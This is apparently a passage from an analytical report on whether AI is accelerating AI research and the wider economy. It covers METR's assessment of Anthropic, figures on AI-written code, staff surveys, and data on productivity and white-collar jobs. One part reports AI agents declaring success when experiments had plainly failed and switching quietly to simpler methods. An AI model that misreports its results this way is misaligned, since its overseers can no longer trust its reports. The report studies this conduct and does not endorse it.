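None of the 540 final solutions that Jaffe and Sherburn examined contained an invented component, meaning one with no precedent in published work. This is limited evidence about AI's ability to invent, because none of the human solutions contained one either. Forty hours on one chip may be too little time for anyone to invent something and make it work.

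Jaffe and Sherburn found a clearer weakness in how models judged results. The strongest human participants first measured how much a score varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check for this variation. Models also did worse when Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method in four of the problems, and the efficiency of two models fell by half or more. With so few problems, the drop could be due to chance, and the experts never attempted the harder version.

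In a related comparison that Anthropic made in April 2026, judges preferred Claude Mythos Preview's research decisions to people's 64% of the time. That figure depends on who the judges were and which decisions they saw, whereas TasteVal measures what the chosen experiments achieved.

### Work that a computer can't score

Epoch AI tested models on work that its staff do, such as planning research projects, designing graphics and drafting short articles. People graded the results against the standard Epoch expects of an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the leading models scored 65% on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported 82% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 65% for GPT-6.2 Astra. None of the six models in the November test met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude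 models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stopped at their first attempt and struggled to pick out the main findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. This is a serious problem for self-improvement without human help, because AI needs to recognise better work to choose reliably which results to build on.

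The test is small, and Epoch both set and graded the tasks. Counting only passes also misses progress, since a model can improve from 65% to 82% without passing any task. Still, the result is a useful check on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra score about the same. If models with the same ECI score can differ by 17 percentage points on real work, estimates of how much each ECI point adds to research are less certain than they look.

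Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, had a team of AI agents try to produce four machine-learning papers, from first idea to finished text. Three failed while the agents were running or evaluating experiments. A conference for AI-written research accepted the fourth. The agents tended to switch to a simpler method when the planned one proved difficult, and sometimes declared success when an experiment had plainly failed. Four attempts with older models can't establish a failure rate, but METR saw a similar weakness in a newer model, Claude Mythos 5, which chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information on an open-ended research task.

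Karpathy's experiment helps explain why automatic scoring matters so much. Only about 3% of the agent's changes helped, but that was enough because the computer automatically discarded the rest. At ten minutes each, a person would have needed 117 hours to judge all 700 changes. A poor choice of research question wastes far more time, because the mistake may only become clear after months of work.

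Even automatic checks can miss many problems. In March 2026, METR found that project maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written code changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark. Research on the largest models is harder to check, because an idea that works on one chip may fail at full scale, and testing it at that scale can cost millions of dollars.

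### The experiment nobody has published

None of these tests shows how much faster a whole laboratory would progress with more AI researchers. A company could find out by randomly assigning its research teams to one of four groups: the usual resources, ten times as many AI workers, ten times as much experimental compute, or both increases.

If teams with ten times as many AI workers progress twice as fast with the usual number of chips, that would roughly fit the pessimistic assumption that labour makes up a third of research effort. If they progress five times as fast, AI workers can make up for much of a chip shortage, and acceleration through software alone becomes far more plausible. If extra workers speed up research only a little on their own but a great deal when they also have extra compute, experiments are the bottleneck.

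The company could also give some teams an older model, as METR did in its pilot, to measure the effect of better AI as well as the effect of more AI. Some teams should get only a broad goal and choose their own questions and measures of success. The fairest way to judge their work would be to try it in a large training run months later. This would be expensive, and managers would have to accept losing chips for promising projects through random assignment. But a small share of a company's experimental compute would be enough for a first trial.

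## Evidence from inside AI companies

No company has published an experiment like that, but Anthropic has let outsiders study its research from within. They estimated that in late 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year or two earlier, mostly because of AI. Other figures from AI companies, such as how much code they write, are consistent with that estimate but are hard to convert into a rate of progress.

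### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The closest look so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news report on the assessment, METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the METR staff did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

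METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It compared how fast scores rose before and after October 2025:

| Comparison | Speed-up since October 2025 |
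|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise |

Anthropic's models improved at 1.9 times the old rate, gaining in one year what would previously have taken almost two. Other choices of method give a wider range of estimates than the confidence interval, so the estimate depends on the method at least as much as on chance.

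METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, in which case 1.9 is too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the other companies' models may distort the comparison. Which explanation is right matters because a 40% speed-up is much less remarkable than a doubling.

All these figures describe well-specified tasks of the kind benchmarks can score, and METR is unsure how closely the figures track broader ability. Anthropic's models are also nearing the maximum score on many benchmarks, which would tend to hide further progress.

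### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's progress is now twice as fast as before, it would be 1.2 times as fast without that contribution. The 80% applies only to the present, because METR thinks other factors probably contributed to the initial speed-up in late 2025.

METR's reasoning is only partly public. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the most obvious alternative explanation, did not cause the acceleration. That leaves other explanations, such as better data or a good idea that people had without AI. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the speed-up to AI. Outsiders therefore have to treat the 80% as the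 opinion of well-informed people. Anthropic's safety policy has a warning threshold for this kind of acceleration, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the company's models had crossed it by July.

Cotra worked out how much more productive Anthropic's researchers would have to be for AI to double the pace:

1. A model's ability depends on training compute and on algorithms. Suppose both used to contribute equally, and compute still grows at its old rate. Algorithms then have to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Cotra puts the figure at 2.5 to 3, and uses 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it.
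2. Better algorithms take experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, research labour has to rise by the square of that figure, which is 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy improvements sooner. After several months of it, the necessary gain may be about tenfold.

Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to the estimate. The agreement is weak support, because each step of the estimate allows a wide range of values and staff have misjudged such gains before. The second step is especially sensitive. If labour makes up only a third of research effort, as other estimates suggest, the gain has to be the cube of the overall speed-up, or 8 to 27 times. So if AI has doubled Anthropic's pace, researchers are probably better at making up for scarce experimental compute than the pessimistic models assume. Alternatively,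 AI may have contributed less to the speed-up than METR thinks.

### Redactions and bottlenecks

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the assessment, and METR could disclose the removals. METR states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for its conclusions. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

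If everything were published, readers could see whether they would have reached the same conclusion, though they might still disagree, because METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic also cancelled, midway, a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, which is a reason to want more than one evaluator.

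Lorica reports that METR found no bottlenecks that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports the same finding and adds that METR saw no strongly diminishing returns. Both findings count against the idea that AI research is about to stall, though the analysis behind them is redacted.

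The absence of a visible bottleneck is weak evidence about later years. By Amdahl's law, if human judgement makes up 10% of a project, speeding up everything else can make the project at most ten times faster. But when the project runs twice as fast, that judgement takes only 20% of the time, and few people would call it a bottleneck. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

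### Eight times the code

The best-known figures from AI companies are for the share of their code that AI writes. In May 2026, Claude wrote over 80% of the code merged at Anthropic, up from only a few percent before the company introduced its programming agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave a similar share in April 2026, but he included code that models had only co-authored.

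The share of code written by AI is easy to misread. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI wrote 90% of the code on many of the company's teams, news articles applied the figure to the whole company. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated that the company-wide average at the time was closer to 50%. Even an accurate share doesn't measure speed, because a programmer who has AI write all their code may finish sooner, later or at the same time.

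In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated what eight times the code would mean for research. He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time on code and the other half on thinking, planning experiments and talking to colleagues. If AI helps only with code, and the two kinds of work have an elasticity of substitution of 1, then

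rise in a researcher's output = 8^0.5 = 2.83

The answer barely changes if code and other work replace each other more or less easily than that:

| Elasticity of substitution | Code written per hour | Time now spent on code | Researcher's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times as much | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times as much | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times as much | 83% | 2.91 times |

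If code is a poor substitute for other research work, researchers spend less time on coding once AI speeds it up, and more on the rest of their research. To produce eight times as much code, they would then have to write it more than 20 times as fast. If code is a good substitute, they spend more time on coding, so a much smaller gain in speed is enough to produce the same increase.

The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, and Kwa gives several reasons to doubt this. AI probably speeds up routine code more than important code, which lowers the estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's first trial with programmers, the central estimate was that AI used 1.83 times as many lines, with a wide margin of error. At that rate, the eightfold rise in code shrinks to 4.4-fold, and the estimated rise in researchers'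 output shrinks to about twofold. Finally, people now write code they would not have bothered with before. Anthropic gives the example of more than 800 fixes Claude made in April 2026, which an engineer estimated would have taken a person four years. The fixes made one class of errors a thousand times rarer, but nobody would have spent four years on them, so Anthropic did not save four years of research.

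Kwa settles on about 2.5 times for the effect of coding agents alone, and says that others at METR disagree with his assumptions. AI help with other work would raise the figure. If AI made the non-coding half of the work 1.3 times as productive, an estimate of 2.83 times would rise to 3.22.

More productive researchers still need chips for experiments. Kwa cites a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which research speed rises with labour to the power of 0.55, so a 2.83-fold rise in labour makes research 1.77 times as fast. Training compute also improves models, and AI doesn't speed up its growth. If compute and algorithms used to contribute equally, as in Cotra's first step, models improve only (1 + 1.77) ÷ 2 = 1.4 times as fast. Eight times the code is therefore compatible with a 40% speed-up, the same as METR's figure with all developers included. But Kwa's estimate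 is for the spring, and Anthropic had better models by October.

### What employees report

Staff estimates are another indirect source. The fourfold gain reported with Claude Mythos Preview was the median answer from 130 employees on Anthropic's research teams in March 2026. Anthropic finds this plausible but expects the true gain was somewhat lower. An outside estimate in *My picture of the present in AI*, made shortly before Anthropic announced the model, put the speed-up of research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at only about 1.6 times, up from 1.4 at the start of the year.

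Part of the disagreement may come from what people are asked. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and asked separately about speed and value. Speed is how much longer the same tasks would take without AI. Value is how much more useful a person's work is overall with AI, which rises little if AI mainly helps with unimportant tasks. The median answer was 3 times for speed and between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on the wording.

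On one of the value questions, the median respondent recalled a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025, reported 2 times for March 2026 and expected 2.5 times for March 2027. Respondents said they would give up a median of 29% of a month's salary to keep their AI tools for that month. This suggests that they believed their own answers about the gains, but it does not show that those answers were accurate.

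Some respondents appear to have exaggerated their gains. METR examined seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how badly the programmers in METR's first trial had misjudged their own gains. The sample was also poor, since METR received replies from only about 2% of the people it emailed, and most respondents worked outside the leading AI companies.

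The companies' own surveys have had similar problems. When Anthropic used a staff survey to argue that one of its earlier models carried little risk of automating research, METR (2026) found the survey to be weak evidence, partly because it was small and badly framed. Surveys are most useful when a company asks the same people the same questions repeatedly, because a constant tendency to exaggerate would then matter less.

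### Shares of work and compute

In September 2026 Anthropic published a more systematic measure of what AI does in its research. It said that Claude leads 26% of its AI research and development work, meaning that Claude does most of a task from general instructions while people supervise (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026). The figure was below 1% in February, according to a Chinese news report that also describes the method (IT之家, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026). Anthropic drew up about 15,000 research and development tasks from its internal records and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how much AI did in each category, and a separate copy of Claude graded the result. Claude was at least a collaborator on more than 90% of the work, but did not run any of it entirely by itself.

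The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is striking and fits METR's finding, but it measures who does the work rather than how fast the work goes, and the tasks that AI leads may be easy or unimportant. Another weakness is that Claude also judged whether its own programming sessions succeeded and whether it chose better next steps than Anthropic's researchers. For that comparison, Anthropic deliberately picked 129 moments when the researcher was about to take a detour, so Claude's 64% win rate doesn't mean that it has better judgement than the researchers in general.

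Anthropic also gave Claude agents a whole AI safety project, which was to train a strong model under a weaker model's supervision without losing much of the strong model's ability. Two researchers recovered about 23% of the lost ability in a week. The agents recovered 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not carry over cleanly to full-size models. The result supports the view that AI is strongest where someone else has already defined success.

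OpenAI reports that the share of its research compute going to internal coding models has risen a hundredfold. Since a share can't exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less. If it rose from 0.1% to 10%, for example, OpenAI would still use nine tenths of its research compute for other things. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the share has to reach about half for the feedback to sustain itself, even on favourable assumptions. Without knowing the starting share, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how close it is to that level. The increase does show that the company thinks AI workers are worth a rapidly growing amount of compute that it could have used for experiments.

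### The sceptical case

Before METR's assessment, Ramez Naam, a technology writer, was among those who doubted that AI progress had really accelerated. The public data gave sceptics a reasonable case. Mowshowitz, who disagrees with them, concedes that someone looking only at released models could see one jump, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise the same rate of progress as before. A company can produce such a jump without a feedback loop by training a much larger model, after which progress returns to its old pace. Anthropic might also prepare its models especially well for the benchmarks in its own index.

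Revenue figures can mislead in a similar way. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. As Anthropic became a larger part of the total, combined growth sped up, even if neither company's own growth did.

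METR's data on unreleased models greatly weakens the argument that the apparent speed-up reflects a single jump. Mowshowitz reports that adding those models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 and showed that scores kept climbing quickly after the jump. METR's finding on training compute is also evidence against the idea that Anthropic simply trained larger models at a faster rate.

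A fair comparison of AI models has to date them all in the same way. Otherwise, including unreleased models can make progress look faster than it is. Suppose that scores rise steadily by one point a month and that companies release each model three months after finishing it. If an analyst dates the older models by their release and the newest, unreleased one by its completion, scores will appear to have risen by 15 points in the last year instead of 12, making progress look 25% faster than it was.

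Even the lowest of METR's alternative estimates is above 1, so the claim that nothing has changed is now hard to defend. More moderate skepticism is still reasonable, because the speed-up may be closer to 1.4 than to 2 and largely confined to tasks that a computer can score, and the evidence that AI caused it is mostly secret.

### Why twice as fast is not self-sustaining

Even if AI has doubled the pace of progress, the faster pace might not last. Suppose algorithmic efficiency used to triple every year and β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find, is 0.5. AI then makes research twice as fast but doesn't improve further, while the company keeps adding people and chips as before. By Jones's equation, progress slows to 1.4 times its old pace after one year and 1.2 times after two, because the company reaches the harder problems sooner.

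For AI progress to continue at double its earlier pace, research effort has to grow twice as fast as it used to. If effort previously tripled every year, it now has to grow ninefold every year, with AI contributing the additional threefold gain. A lasting doubled pace is therefore evidence that AI's contribution keeps growing. Cotra makes the same point, which is the best argument that METR observed more than a single improvement in tools.

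It is still not a self-sustaining acceleration, because Anthropic was adding both people and chips. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but compute was still growing, threefold a year by Kwa's estimate. Nobody has observed how the pace would change if a company stopped adding chips.

An average over twelve months also can't show whether the pace was still rising at the end. An average speed-up of 1.9 could equally describe a company that moved to a new constant pace in October 2025 or one whose pace rose from 1.4 times the old rate in the first six months to 2.4 times in the last six, and may keep rising.

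The estimates of researchers' productivity also do not clearly reach the threshold of 15% more research effort per ECI point, or roughly a tenfold rise over 16 points. Cotra's tenfold gain is in labour alone, so if labour counts for half of research effort, total effort rises only about threefold. The models behind that gain were also more than 16 points ahead.

### What companies could publish

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report how much of their research AI does, how well people oversee the AI agents that do it, and how they divide their compute. Anthropic has published initial figures for each, and plans to give evaluators from several organisations enough access to monitor these figures.

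Those three would answer only some of the questions above. Others would help to separate a growing feedback loop from a busy company:

- **Spending on people and on computation.** If AI is replacing research labour, the share of the budget that goes to computation should rise. The part that pays for running AI researchers should be listed separately from the part that pays for experiments.
- **Researchers' time.** Kwa's calculation needs to know how much time people spend on code now and how much they spent before AI. A company could find out from a short, regular survey.
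- **Staff numbers by role.** A company that keeps hiring engineers at the old rate has probably not automated most of their work.
- **Performance with and without AI.** Results from people alone, AI alone and both together on the same research tasks would show whether people still add anything.
- **The value of AI's help.** METR recommends asking managers how much more valuable their teams' work has become, because they may judge this better than the people using the tools.
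- **Algorithmic progress at a fixed amount of compute.** This comes closest to measuring the feedback itself, though it is also the figure companies most want to hide from competitors. They could give it to an evaluator, who would publish only whether the rate was rising.
- **Permissions and incidents.** A record of what AI agents may do without approval, and of attempts to get around those limits, would show whether human oversight keeps up with the research.

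The figures would be much more useful if several companies measured them the same way and published them every few months. Repeated measurements would show whether a doubled pace is holding steady or still rising. Comparable measurements would help detect a feedback loop that runs through the whole industry rather than any one company.

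## Output and employment statistics so far

By late 2026, regular economy-wide statistics showed an enormous boom in data-centre construction but no clear change in productivity growth, the subject of models of explosive growth. Hiring of young people into office jobs had weakened, and economists still dispute why.

### What data centres add to GDP

US spending on data centres and the computers and communications equipment inside them has reached about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of gross domestic product (GDP). Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, estimated the effect on output with FRB/US, the Federal Reserve staff's forecasting model. He compared the economy with a simulated one in which this spending had stayed on its 2015–2022 trend.

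By the third quarter of 2026, spending was above trend by 1.3% of GDP but had raised GDP by only about 0.3%. Most of the difference comes from imports, which add to output in the countries that make the equipment. GDP counts only what a country produces itself, and Furman assumes that companies bought three quarters of the extra equipment and construction abroad. The remaining quarter comes to about 0.3% of GDP.

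The boom also raised share prices, and richer shareholders spend more. Including this effect, Furman estimates that the boom raised GDP by about 0.6% in total and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. He warns that these results come from a single model, and that trade data suggest an even higher import share, which would reduce the effect of construction.

Neither figure measures what AI does once it is running. Building a data centre adds the same amount to GDP whether or not anyone later uses it. Furman leaves productivity gains out of the calculation. He believes a small gain has begun but calls the signs of it "debatable and not large". The 0.6% could also disappear. If the construction boom and the gains in AI shares both ended, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second, according to his model.

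### Has productivity growth changed?

Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, thinks AI has begun to raise productivity. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports his view that AI had entered a "harvest phase" after productivity growth doubled in 2025. His argument relies on a pattern called the J-curve. Companies that adopt a new technology first spend money on training staff and reorganising work. This produces little measurable output at first, so productivity looks weak until the benefits appear.

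In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), four economists at the Federal Reserve Board, make the best recent case that AI has had little economic effect so far. They examined investment, adoption, prices, jobs and productivity, mostly with data available by June 2026. They agree that American productivity growth has risen in recent years, but most of the rise came before generative AI had spread, so AI probably did not cause it. They describe the effects on the labour market as small and mixed. The timing is strong evidence that AI did not start the pickup in productivity growth, though AI could still have helped to sustain it. The economists expect large and lasting effects later.

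Company executives also report little change. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. About 69% of the firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

| Average effect of AI at the executive's own firm | Past three years | Next three years (expected) |
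|---|---|---|
| Productivity, all four countries | +0.3% | +1.4% |
| Productivity, United States | about +0.3% | +2.3% |
| Employment, all four countries | about 0 | −0.7% |
| Employment, United States | −0.1% | −1.2% |

Almost nine in ten executives surveyed said AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity, and more than nine in ten said the same of employment. The survey has no comparison group, so each executive had to guess how the firm would have done without AI. Executives on these panels have a good record of forecasting their own firms' sales and employment a year ahead, which makes their answers more credible than those in an ordinary opinion poll. But that record comes from normal years, so it is less useful if AI changes the economy abruptly.

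The survey could not have detected a forecast of explosive growth. Its highest answer option was an effect of more than 5%, which Yotzov and colleagues counted as 7.5%. Even if every executive had chosen it, the average would have been 7.5% over three years, or about 2.4% a year. The survey also leaves out companies that do not exist yet, which may make the most use of AI workers.

Changes in expectations may be more informative than their level. In early 2025, British executives expected AI to reduce employment by 0.8% over three years. By the following winter, they expected a 1.4% reduction, with about two thirds of it coming from hiring fewer people.

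### From code to finished software

Programmers have adopted AI more fully than most workers, so software should be an early test of whether faster work leads to more output. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company whose chief technology officer told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The measure of output was the number of pull requests, which are sets of code changes that programmers submit for inclusion in the product. The data cover 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

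Monthly pull requests per active developer rose by a factor of 2.09, from 21.2 to 44.3. To separate the effect of AI from other changes at the company, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, then subtracted the change among developers whose AI use stayed the same. They estimate that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the April 2026 level of use. Two other methods gave average gains of 14% and 18%, and neither estimate clearly rules out zero. He and colleagues think those methods understate a gain that grows with use.

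The typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that the developers didn't meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. But the company offered unusually good conditions, with unlimited access to AI tools, and nobody measured how much the extra code was worth. In repositories the company started before 2022, the gain was only about 12% and could be due to chance.

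In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how much software was released and used, as well as how much code was written. In a sample of more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub, they matched those who adopted AI with similar developers who did not. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of saved changes by 40%. Adding agents that work with the programmer brought the total gain to 140%, and agents that work alone brought it to 180%. But developers with AI started only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases, according to MIT Sloan. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total use did not rise.

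Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the work that people still do between writing code and releasing it, and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. For example, suppose coding makes up half the cost of a release, and planning, testing and review make up the other half. With that elasticity, 2.8 times as much coding raises releases by 24%, and even unlimited coding raises them by only 26% unless the other half also speeds up.

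Such a bottleneck began to form in code review at the company that He and colleagues studied. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers rose by half, so each reviewer had twice as much to check. The company increasingly gave this work to AI, which is one way to relieve the bottleneck. The share of pull requests with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share with comments from a person fell from 39% to 21%. Developers did not have to undo more changes than before, which suggests that quality held up, although some faults take longer to appear.

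The elasticity of 0.25 therefore describes how people and AI worked together during the study, and it could rise as AI takes over review and testing. The flat use of apps reflects a different kind of limit, because people have only so many hours a day to use software, however fast companies produce it.

### The missing white-collar jobs

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies labour markets, and the group RAISE US estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than expected. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. Employers had mostly stopped hiring rather than laid people off. In industries that use AI widely, the share of job advertisements aimed at beginners was 3% to 8% below its recent average, while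 it barely changed across the whole economy.

The report estimates that about 33.4 million people would now have white-collar jobs if such employment had kept growing on its 2005–2019 trend, about 1.5 million more than the actual 31.9 million. The estimate is very sensitive to the assumed trend. Assuming growth half a percentage point a year lower after 2019 would eliminate more than a million of the missing jobs. *Three Million Missing Jobs*, by Gad Levanon, the Burning Glass Institute's chief economist, had earlier estimated a gap of about 3 million for a wider group of industries.

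There are good reasons to expect a lower trend. The report mentions higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. Slower labour-force growth would also reduce job creation. Barr (2026) said in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* that both had been near zero over the previous year. That can't be the whole explanation, because other industries kept hiring after 2023.

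The timing is also evidence against AI as the original cause. The decline began only five months after ChatGPT's release, when few companies had AI that could do much office work. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) also dates its start to long before AI threatened jobs more widely. AI may have prolonged the decline, but the total of 1.5 million does not measure how many of the jobs would have returned without AI.

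### Young workers in exposed occupations

Brynjolfsson and two colleagues made a better comparison using payroll records from ADP, which serves roughly one in six American workers. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could affect, then compared people aged 22 to 25 in highly exposed occupations with people of the same age in less exposed ones.

In the August 2026 version of *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen put employment in the exposed group 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with the other group. The gap was 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers show no such gap, and neither base pay nor total employment shows a clear effect. The gap comes mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, as in the Burning Glass report.

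The 19% gap combines a fall of about 11% in the exposed group's employment between November 2022 and June 2026 with growth of about 10% in the comparison group's (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). It therefore does not mean that AI has eliminated 19% of these jobs. Some of the comparison group's growth may come from young people who could not find work in an exposed occupation. If each group starts with 100 people and five move from the exposed group to the comparison group, the gap becomes about 10% although nobody has lost work.

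Fortune (2026) lists the explanations that critics have offered, including interest rates, over-hiring by technology companies, remote work and distortions from the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of them:

- **Interest rates.** The gap remains after they allow for how strongly rate rises affected different jobs, and it kept widening long after rates had peaked. In an earlier reply, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, accept that rates affect total employment, but find them a poor explanation for the much larger fall among beginners.
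- **Over-hiring.** The gap remains without technology firms and computer occupations. By November 2022, the exposed young workers had also returned to roughly their position before the pandemic, so the later fall did more than reverse a boom.
- **Education.** This explanation does better. The gap shrinks when they account for education, which suggests that part of it reflects a weaker market for graduates in general.

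The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising where people use it to help with their own work. This pattern is the best evidence that AI plays some part, since interest rates would not obviously produce it. However, some of the trends began before generative AI was widely used, the gap is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys, and estimates that allow for changes in each firm's total hiring depend heavily on the method. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and do not claim to have measured the effect of AI.

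Most executives could accurately report no effect on employment even if the payroll study is right, because young people in occupations exposed to AI are a small part of most workforces. A Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard, which Yotzov and colleagues cite, found near-zero effects on earnings and employment. It covers chatbots up to 2024, before companies had agents that could complete long tasks.

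### Why small effects settle so little

An explosive process and an ordinary improvement can look the same for years. Suppose AI adds 0.1 percentage points to growth this year. On one path its contribution levels off at 0.3, and on the other it doubles every year:

| AI's contribution to yearly growth | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels off | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
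| Doubles every year | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 3.2 |

If productivity growth varies by about one percentage point from year to year for other reasons, the paths are impossible to tell apart before about the fifth year. By the usual statistical standard, a lasting gain of 0.3 points would take more than 40 years to distinguish from chance, while a gain of two points might take only a year or two. Economic statistics can therefore confirm an explosion that has already begun, but they are of little use for predicting one.

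Current figures rule out some claims about the present, such as that AI has already replaced a large part of the workforce. They are weaker evidence about AI that can do whole jobs, because few firms yet use such AI for much of their work. Small effects don't support predictions of explosive growth either, since any useful office technology could produce them. Similarly, supporters of the J-curve can explain away any weak figure unless they specify when productivity has to rise.

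### Which figures would move first

AI investment has already risen, and *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) projects that it will average 3.6% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, a larger share than the American canal, railway or electrification booms reached. This investment reflects companies' expectations of AI, which may be wrong. *Can AI Productivity Grow Fast Enough to Justify Big Tech's Spending?* (Knowledge at Wharton, 2026) warns that the investment may pay off only if productivity nearly triples.

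The ratio of AI revenue to spending on chips and data centres is a better early sign, because the economic feedback loop needs revenue from AI to fund its expansion. Five large technology companies together made capital investments of about $97 billion in 2020 and more than $400 billion in 2025. Van Nieuwerburgh projects more than $800 billion for 2026, which would exceed their combined operating cash flow for the first time. An explosion would look more likely if customers' payments for AI caught up with this spending while the spending kept growing.

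Prices should also react early. Cheap AI workers would lower the price of the services they provide, and customers would buy much more of those services. So far, the clearest price movement has been upward. Liberty Street Economics (2026), a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, finds that demand from AI companies has been raising prices for two years and making consumer electronics more expensive. Carollo and colleagues find that software prices have risen as well. These increases are signs of a construction boom that is running short of supplies.

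The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* updates the payroll comparison regularly, so it would show a further fall in hiring long before national employment changed. But fewer jobs are a sign of faster growth only if output also rises. The most useful figure would be output per hour in finance, information and professional services, where AI can do much of the work. Axios puts these sectors at more than 40% of American GDP. If their annual productivity growth rose by five percentage points, growth in the whole economy would rise by about two, so the change would be easier to see in the sector figures. For software to show a similar gain, releases and actual use would have to start growing as fast as the amount of code.

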